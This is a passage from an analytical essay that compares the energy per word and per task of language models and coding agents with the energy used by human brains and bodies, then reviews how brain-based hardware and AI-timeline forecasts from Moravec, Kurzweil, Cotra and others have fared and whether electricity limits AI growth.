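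For the machines, he took measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia GPUs from *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) and counted each word as two tokens. The models used less energy per word than people, and a statistical test gave a probability below 0.1% that so large a difference would arise by chance. That probability means little, because he assumed the distribution of speaking rates and the models are not a random sample. But the gap itself is large. In the benchmark's data, Qwen 3 32B uses 0.3 joules per word at its most efficient batch size, a twentieth of the human figure.

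The model's advantage over a person depends on how many users share the GPU. By the fitted formula, the same model would use 20 joules per word with one user and less than 6 with four. These figures cover only the GPU, which Chung and colleagues say accounts for 50 to 70% of a data centre's energy. If the rest of the data centre doubles the total, the model needs eight users to match a person.

The energy per word also depends on the model's size. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) estimates the electricity per token that some commercial models use. At two tokens per word, that is 3.5 joules per word for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, 18 for GPT-5.3-codex and 48 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The companies don't publish how they run these models, so the estimates could be well off. If the estimates are roughly right, the largest of the three models uses eight times as much energy per word as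 a person talking.

Energy per spoken word is a doubtful measure for both people and language models. People write a careful report much more slowly than they talk, and a writer who finishes 10 words a minute uses 120 joules per word, 20 times the figure for speech. For language models, the count includes the long reasoning that precedes many answers. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* itself argues against comparing models by energy per token, because some need many more tokens than others for the same task.

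### Joules per task

Measuring the energy used per finished task avoids this problem. Chung and colleagues tested a range of open models on B200 GPUs, each with the settings that used the least energy. An average conversational reply had 717 tokens and took 184 joules, as much as a brain uses in nine seconds. An average answer to a reasoning problem had 6,988 tokens and took 4,625 joules, as much as a brain uses in just under four minutes. A person's brain would use more energy than the model if solving the problem took longer than that.

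Agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a file editor, use far more energy. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The logs contain 752 tasks and almost a billion tokens, about 95% of which were earlier context that the model read again. The model reread about 260 tokens for every token it wrote. Batching can't spread the energy used for rereading among users, because each user's context is different.

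Nobody outside the company can measure its servers' energy use, so Vartziotis and colleagues estimated it from the token counts. Their method, which includes the rereading, gives about 250 kilowatt-hours. EcoLogits, an existing estimator that ignores input tokens, gives about 10 kilowatt-hours. Neither method has been checked against measurements with contexts this long, and the true figure may well lie between them. If the engineer had started each task in a new session, the higher estimate would have been about 60% lower.

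If the tasks used 250 kilowatt-hours in total, the average task used 0.33 kilowatt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 17 hours. Many of the tasks were small, and the agent used no tools in nearly half of them. The engineer's whole body, at 100 watts day and night, would have used 168 kilowatt-hours over the same ten weeks.

The table converts each result into the time that a brain or a whole body could run on the same energy.

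| Task | Energy | Brain, 20 W | Whole body, 100 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational reply | 184 J | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Answer to a reasoning problem | 4.6 kJ | 4 minutes | 46 seconds |
| Failed coding task on a local agent | 11 kJ | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Code task, by EcoLogits | 48 kJ | 40 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Claude Code task, with rereading | 1.2 MJ | 17 hours | 3.3 hours |

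The third row comes from *AgentStop* (2026), which studied agents that run on a user's own computer. A small open model working on real software bugs solved 18.8% of them and used 3.0 watt-hours on each one it failed to solve. If successful attempts took as much energy as failed ones, the total energy per solved bug would be 16 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 48 minutes. Leaving out the failed attempts would make the agent look five times as efficient as it was.

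In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) account for the quality of a model's answers by dividing its accuracy by the energy it uses per question. They sent about a million questions, one at a time, to models small enough for a personal computer. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better chips contributed a factor of 5.9, and better models contributed a factor of 3.1 that a count of operations per joule would miss. But the measure counts easy and hard questions equally, so a tiny model that answers only easy questions can outscore a large one that answers nearly everything.

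None of these studies timed people on the same tasks and graded both sets of results, so the table can show how long a person would have to take to use as much energy as the model, but not whether the person or the model uses less. A shared model almost certainly uses less energy than a person to give a short answer. On long agent tasks, either could use less.

### Training and learning

Everything so far leaves out how the person and the model acquired their abilities. Olin-Ammentorp equates 25 years of human life with the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. He counts the whole body's 100 watts:

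100 watts × 25 years = 22 megawatt-hours

The brain alone would use 4.4 megawatt-hours in that time.

For the training side of the comparison, a rough calculation gives an energy use reasonably close to Olin-Ammentorp's figure. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token of text. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters would need 200 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs. H100s running at 35% of their peak deliver about 2.3 × 10^11 FLOP/J when the energy used by the rest of the data centre is included. At that rate, the training run would use 14 megawatt-hours.

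However, developers now often train small models on far more text than this rule suggests, because the extra text improves a small model, which is still cheaper to run than a large one. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, the same model would take 710 megawatt-hours to train, as much as 32 people use in their first 25 years. Estimating a model's training energy therefore requires knowing the amount of text as well as the model's size.

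People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Someone who heard 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would reach 1.8 billion words, or 3.5 billion tokens, by the age of 25. Even that impossibly high total is less than a fiftieth of the 200 billion tokens in the smaller training run. People also keep learning while they work, on the same 20 watts, and can use a new fact at once. Language models normally have fixed weights after training. They can use new information while it remains in their context, but they have to reread it for every token they write.

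### What belongs in the account?

A great advantage of a trained model over an educated person is that its owner can copy it. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the largest training runs use billions of watt-hours. One billion watt-hours is as much energy as 46 people use in their first 25 years. If a model trained with that much energy writes 10 billion replies, its training adds 360 joules to each, about twice the energy of a typical conversational reply. If it writes a trillion, training adds less than 4 joules to each. A model that few people use may never make up for the energy used to train it, but running a popular one soon takes more energy than training it did.

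The same method can be applied to a person, whose education serves only one career. Suppose someone learns for 25 years and then works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. Their body uses 57 megawatt-hours over those 65 years, or 0.71 kilowatt-hours per hour of work. That is 36 times the energy the brain uses in an hour at 20 watts. On this basis, the higher estimate of the energy used by an average Claude Code task equals the energy for 28 minutes of human work instead of 17 hours.

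Which human figure to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. The brain's 20 watts is the natural choice for judging the brain as a computer. The whole body's power is the better figure for comparison with a robot that does physical work, because the robot's motors also use energy. Neither figure is much help in deciding whether to build another data centre. People use this energy whether or not a machine does their work, so nearly all of the machine's electricity is additional.

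Some people would also count evolution as part of the brain's training, because a baby starts with abilities that took hundreds of millions of years to develop, while a model starts with random weights. This is partly right, since natural selection shaped the brain's layout and its ways of learning. But the human genome is too small to specify the strength of each synapse. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is 1/78,000 of the low estimate for storage in the brain's synapses. The genome is more like the program that sets up and trains a model than like the trained weights.

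Counting evolution's energy for the brain would also require counting it for the machine, because people wrote the text that language models learn from and designed both the models and the chips. Most of evolution's energy would then appear on both sides, with no sensible way to divide it. It is cleaner to leave evolution out and compare one person's learning with one training run, as long as the comparison also states how many people will use the trained model.

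## How have forecasts based on brain and hardware comparisons fared?

Most forecasts that compare computers with the brain are about price rather than energy. Forecasters estimate the brain's operations per second, extend a trend in the cost of computing, and work out when a machine that fast will become affordable. Moravec's dates for such hardware have been fairly accurate, but Kurzweil's were far too early. A more elaborate forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy now looks about 20 years too late, mainly because she underestimated how quickly AI software would improve.

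### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing speed several times. In the early 1970s, he compared the brain's switching operations with those in computer circuits and got 10^12 operations per second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that fast in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. His later calculations from the retina gave 10^13 in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and 10^14 in 1998. In 2004, he recalled that with the 1988 estimate he had predicted a $10,000 computer of that speed by 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected home computers to reach 10^14 operations per second before 2030 and took $1,000 as the price at which they would make economic sense.

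In 1999, Kurzweil estimated the brain at 2 × 10^16. He predicted in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008) that a $1,000 computer would reach that figure by around 2020. By 2005 he was also using a lower figure, 10^16. He gave 2020 as the date for the lower figure in *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), but 2023 in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book.

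The table compares these predictions with what the same money buys in 2026. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives a price of $25,000 to $35,000 for an H100 without a server. At $30,000, each $1,000 buys 3.3 × 10^13 FP16 FLOP/s.

| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | Predicted price and date | FP16 FLOP/s for that price in 2026 | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | 3.3 × 10^14 | 33 times |
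| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 before 2030 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 1/3 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 by about 2020 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 1/600 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 by about 2023 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 1/300 |

Gaming cards generally offer more arithmetic per dollar than an H100, and $1,000 in 1998 was worth about twice as much as it is now. Either using gaming cards or adjusting for inflation could bring Moravec's second target within reach, but neither would be nearly enough to meet Kurzweil's.

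Moravec and Kurzweil started from the same hardware. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* used the example of Apple's new 1999 iBook, which performed 500 million instructions per second and cost $1,600. To reach his target of 10^14 instructions per second for $1,000 by 2030, computing per dollar had to double every 20 months. Kurzweil's target for 2020 required it to double every ten months. The H100's price implies that it has doubled about every 19 months since 1999. At that rate, it would reach Moravec's target in 2029.

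That result depends on counting FP16 operations, which suit only certain programs. Moravec had in mind the instructions of a general-purpose computer. The nearest equivalent on an H100 is FP32 arithmetic on its ordinary cores, and $1,000 buys only 2.2 × 10^12 of those operations per second. Counted this way, the doubling time is 25 months, and the target he set in 1998 would not be reached until the late 2030s.

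Kurzweil's error came from assuming that growth would keep speeding up. He fitted a curve to the calculations per second that $1,000 had bought during the 20th century:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve rises by 84% a year in 2005 and by 114% a year in 2023, whereas FP16 computing per dollar has grown by an average of 53% a year since 1999. The curve gives 10^17 for 2026, over 3,000 times what $1,000 buys. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking around 2019 and new designs, such as cubes with thousands of layers of circuits, to take over, but no such design has replaced the ordinary chip.

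Moravec forecast hardware prices more accurately than Kurzweil, but Kurzweil's date for human-level AI fits recent forecasts better. Moravec expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about 20 years after the hardware became cheap. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in conversation, by 2029. In early 2026, most forecasts of human-level AI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Kurzweil's date is at the early end of that range, and Moravec's is later than nearly all of it.

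### Communication at $100 an hour

*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) announced a similar forecast by AI Impacts in May 2015, based on traversed edges per second, a measure of how quickly a computer moves information. Matching the brain's estimated 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 edges per second would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at the time. AI Impacts guessed that the speed a dollar buys would grow tenfold every four years. At that rate, the price would fall below $100 an hour, the assumed cost of a human worker, between 2022 and 2029.

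In Nvidia's record run of 2025, each of the 8,192 H100s followed an average of 5 × 10^10 edges per second. Two of the providers that IntuitionLabs checked in October 2026 charged $3.99 an hour for an H100. At that price, matching the brain costs $1,400 to $51,000 an hour. The cost per edge has fallen by a factor of about three in 11 years, while AI Impacts' trend implied a fall by a factor of more than 500.

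The low figure should have dropped below $100 in 2022, and the high figure would have to fall 500-fold in the next three years. Buying the chips would lower the cost somewhat. If the $30,000 price of each H100 is spread over three years, the low figure is about $400 an hour, excluding servers and electricity.

Prices can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices rose by 40% in 2026 as demand for AI services surged. But we can learn little about AI from this forecast's failure. Language models mostly multiply large blocks of numbers and seldom follow links scattered at random across a machine's memory, so they became affordable long before brain-level edge-following did.

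### Intel's petaFLOP/s

In *Moore's Law*, Kelleher, who ran Intel's technology development, projected in 2022 that by the end of the decade "all of us" would on average have 10^15 FLOP/s of computing less than a millisecond away, along with a petabyte (10^15 bytes) of data. The projection has become better known as a forecast that chips will perform 10^15 FLOP/s, which is how Epoch AI cites it but not how Intel put it. Kelleher didn't specify the numerical precision and cited only internal analysis. She also didn't compare the figure with the brain, although it matches the middle of Carlsmith's range.

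If Kelleher's projection is about single chips, the H100 came within 1% of the projected figure at FP16, and passed it at FP8, in the year Kelleher made the projection. Blackwell has since reached more than twice the projected figure at FP16. At FP32 on its ordinary cores, the H100 reaches only a fifteenth of the projected figure.

The projection is far too optimistic if it means that everyone will have their own 10^15 FLOP/s. Eight billion people would need 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. Even at FP4, that would take 230 million Rubin GPUs drawing 530 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States. If people can share hardware, anyone who lives near an AI data centre arguably has access to 10^15 FLOP/s already.

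### Biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated when people could afford a machine that runs as fast as the brain. In her 2020 report, known as "Bio Anchors", Cotra instead used the brain estimate to forecast when developers could afford to *train* a model with human-level abilities, which takes far more computation than running it.

From birth to age 25, a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8 × 10^23 FLOPs, about eight times as many as it took to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. But neural networks need much more experience than people do, so Cotra also considered larger estimates. Some depended on how far ahead the model must learn to plan, from seconds to years, because practising a long task uses more computation than practising a short one. Another was the computation performed by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, nearly all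 of it in nematode worms. She weighted the estimates and combined them.

She then projected how much training computation developers could afford each year. She combined growth in spending, the falling price of computing, and algorithmic progress, meaning methods that achieve the same result with fewer FLOPs. The product of these is called effective compute. Her projection gave a median date in the 2050s for AI that would transform the world. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

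The blogger Scott Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's inputs, and those in a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She forecast that it would make training about 30% more efficient each year, while the gain in Epoch AI's data was 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast.

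Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers couldn't directly optimise for a model that nobody had built. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later work found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements.

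The brain estimate matters less in this kind of forecast than in a comparison of operations per joule. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by 1.8 years. At the actual rate of 10.7-fold a year, it moves the date by about one year. The same error moves the date of energy parity by 6.8 years, because only the chip's efficiency is improving. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030 without any new evidence about the brain.

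Critics had raised several objections before the error became clear:

- Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such break had occurred by early 2026, in Alexander's view, but Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late.
- The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model really depended on one or two inputs. He thought the crucial one was continued progress in hardware, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing.
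- Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress, where it should have used ranges.

Hobbhahn's objection looks the strongest in hindsight. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the present median. That chance would have been higher if her range for algorithmic progress had been wide enough to reflect how little she had studied it. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* described a similar problem in another forecast, where reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart. The commenter said so in the introduction and then mapped out several possible paths.

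### Does enough hardware produce the software?

The long-standing objection to all these forecasts is that a computer as powerful as the brain is useless without the right program. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser when he was a student in the 1970s, held an extreme version of this view. He believed that existing computers were fast enough and that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs. Kurzweil accepted the milder version, calling processing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected engineers to develop the software by scanning the brain in detail and copying its methods, and to have largely mastered it by 2029.

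Moravec replied that computing power determines how quickly people find the software. He argued that AI progressed slowly from 1960 to 1990 because researchers bought cheaper computers rather than faster ones, so their programs still ran at about a million instructions per second. Once the power available to researchers started doubling every year, programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer cars. Faster computers also changed how people wrote the programs. The first useful text readers relied on hand-made rules for the parts of letters, but at ten times the speed a program could learn the letters from examples.

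In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's examples came from fields that needed so much computing that many AI researchers had avoided them. Those researchers worked on problems where progress seemed to be limited by how much knowledge a program had, which faster machines wouldn't obviously increase. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest.

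Moravec answered with a model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, and the workstation starts a million times too slow for human-level AI but doubles in speed every year. A thousand researchers would have adequate machines in year 20. If all but ten lost their jobs and the money went to computers, the remaining ten would have adequate machines in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, so he conceded that computing wasn't the only input.

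The historical record partly supports both sides. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer reached 10^14 calculations per second by 2005, Moravec's full figure for the brain, and nothing like human intelligence followed, as the software objection implies. However, Blue Gene/L would have needed about 30 years at full speed to perform the 10^23 FLOPs that went into GPT-3. Even a researcher who had known exactly how to build a large language model in 2005 couldn't have trained one on it. Comparing hardware with the brain's running speed therefore overstated how ready the machines of 2005 were.

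Since then, abundant computing has produced software roughly as Moravec expected, though neither he nor Kurzweil foresaw how. The brain scans Kurzweil expected to help contributed little. Moravec thought intelligence would develop from commercial robots, in stages resembling animal evolution, but language models learned from text. Hanson was right that knowledge was a bottleneck, but computing overcame it because a large enough network can learn what people have already written down.

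Crox's figures suggest that better algorithms still matter almost as much as more computing. Of the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute, a factor of 3.6 comes from computing and a factor of 3.0 from algorithms, which is 46% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The two are hard to separate, since researchers need computing to test new algorithms. The software objection was a good reason for doubt in 1998, but it is much weaker now because the results have come quickly. Ord notes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that GPT-2, from 2019, could do programming tasks that take a person a few seconds, while recent models can do tasks that take hours. By late 2026, the best agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

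### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Those task lengths have largely replaced brain estimates in forecasting. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a given model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long they take a person. Forecasters extend the trend to tasks that take a person a working day, a week or a year. They no longer need to know how many operations a brain performs, because they can observe what the models do.

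Forecasters still have to decide what length of task is long enough. The AI Futures team, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed that AI would start to speed up its own development substantially once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. That guess is uncertain in much the same way as Cotra's choice of anchors was. Ord also objects that the trend leaves out the cost of doing the work. If longer tasks become much more expensive for AI, it could be capable of a job long before it is cheaper than a person.

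Models such as Davidson's still use brain estimates to help determine how much training computation human-level AI requires. Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a model as large as the brain that plans hours to days ahead, barely changes Cotra's result. He treats such forecasts as small pieces of evidence on a question people know very little about.

### Does electricity limit AI?

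None of these forecasts includes the energy the machine uses, but the omission makes little difference to a company deciding whether to run AI. An H100 and its share of the data centre draw about 1,500 watts. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 15 cents an hour, or 4% of a $4 hourly rent. Over three years, the electricity costs $3,900, compared with about $30,000 for the chip.

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain and H100s run at 35% of their peak, three H100s would provide that much computing for $12 an hour, including 45 cents for electricity. They would use 225 times as much energy as a brain but still cost less than many workers' wages. With the right software, a machine could therefore compete with people long before it matched the brain's energy efficiency.

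The supply of electricity is a bigger problem than its price. In some regions, utilities can't connect new data centres as quickly as developers want to build them. An H100 earns about $2.70 in rent for each kilowatt-hour it uses, so an operator could pay many times the usual price for power, for instance by running gas turbines on site, and still make money. But turbines and transformers can take years to arrive.

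When a site's power supply is fixed, operations per joule determine how much computing it can do. A 100-megawatt data centre could run 67,000 H100s or, on the cautious count, 28,600 Rubins, and the Rubins would perform 3.8 times as many FP8 operations at peak. Chips are scarce too. Customers are paying 40% more to rent a four-year-old chip that does much less per joule, which they would be unlikely to do if power were the only shortage.

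Electricity is the most likely limit on how fast AI grows. The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing 3.6-fold a year, while chips become at most about 1.4 times as efficient each year. Longer runs make up some of the difference, but most of it has to come from more power, which would grow up to 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who uses 100 megawatts today would need a gigawatt in two and a half years and ten gigawatts in five. If the grid can't keep up, training computation will grow more slowly, and forecasts based on the recent pace, including the revised date of 2030, will be too early unless better algorithms compensate.
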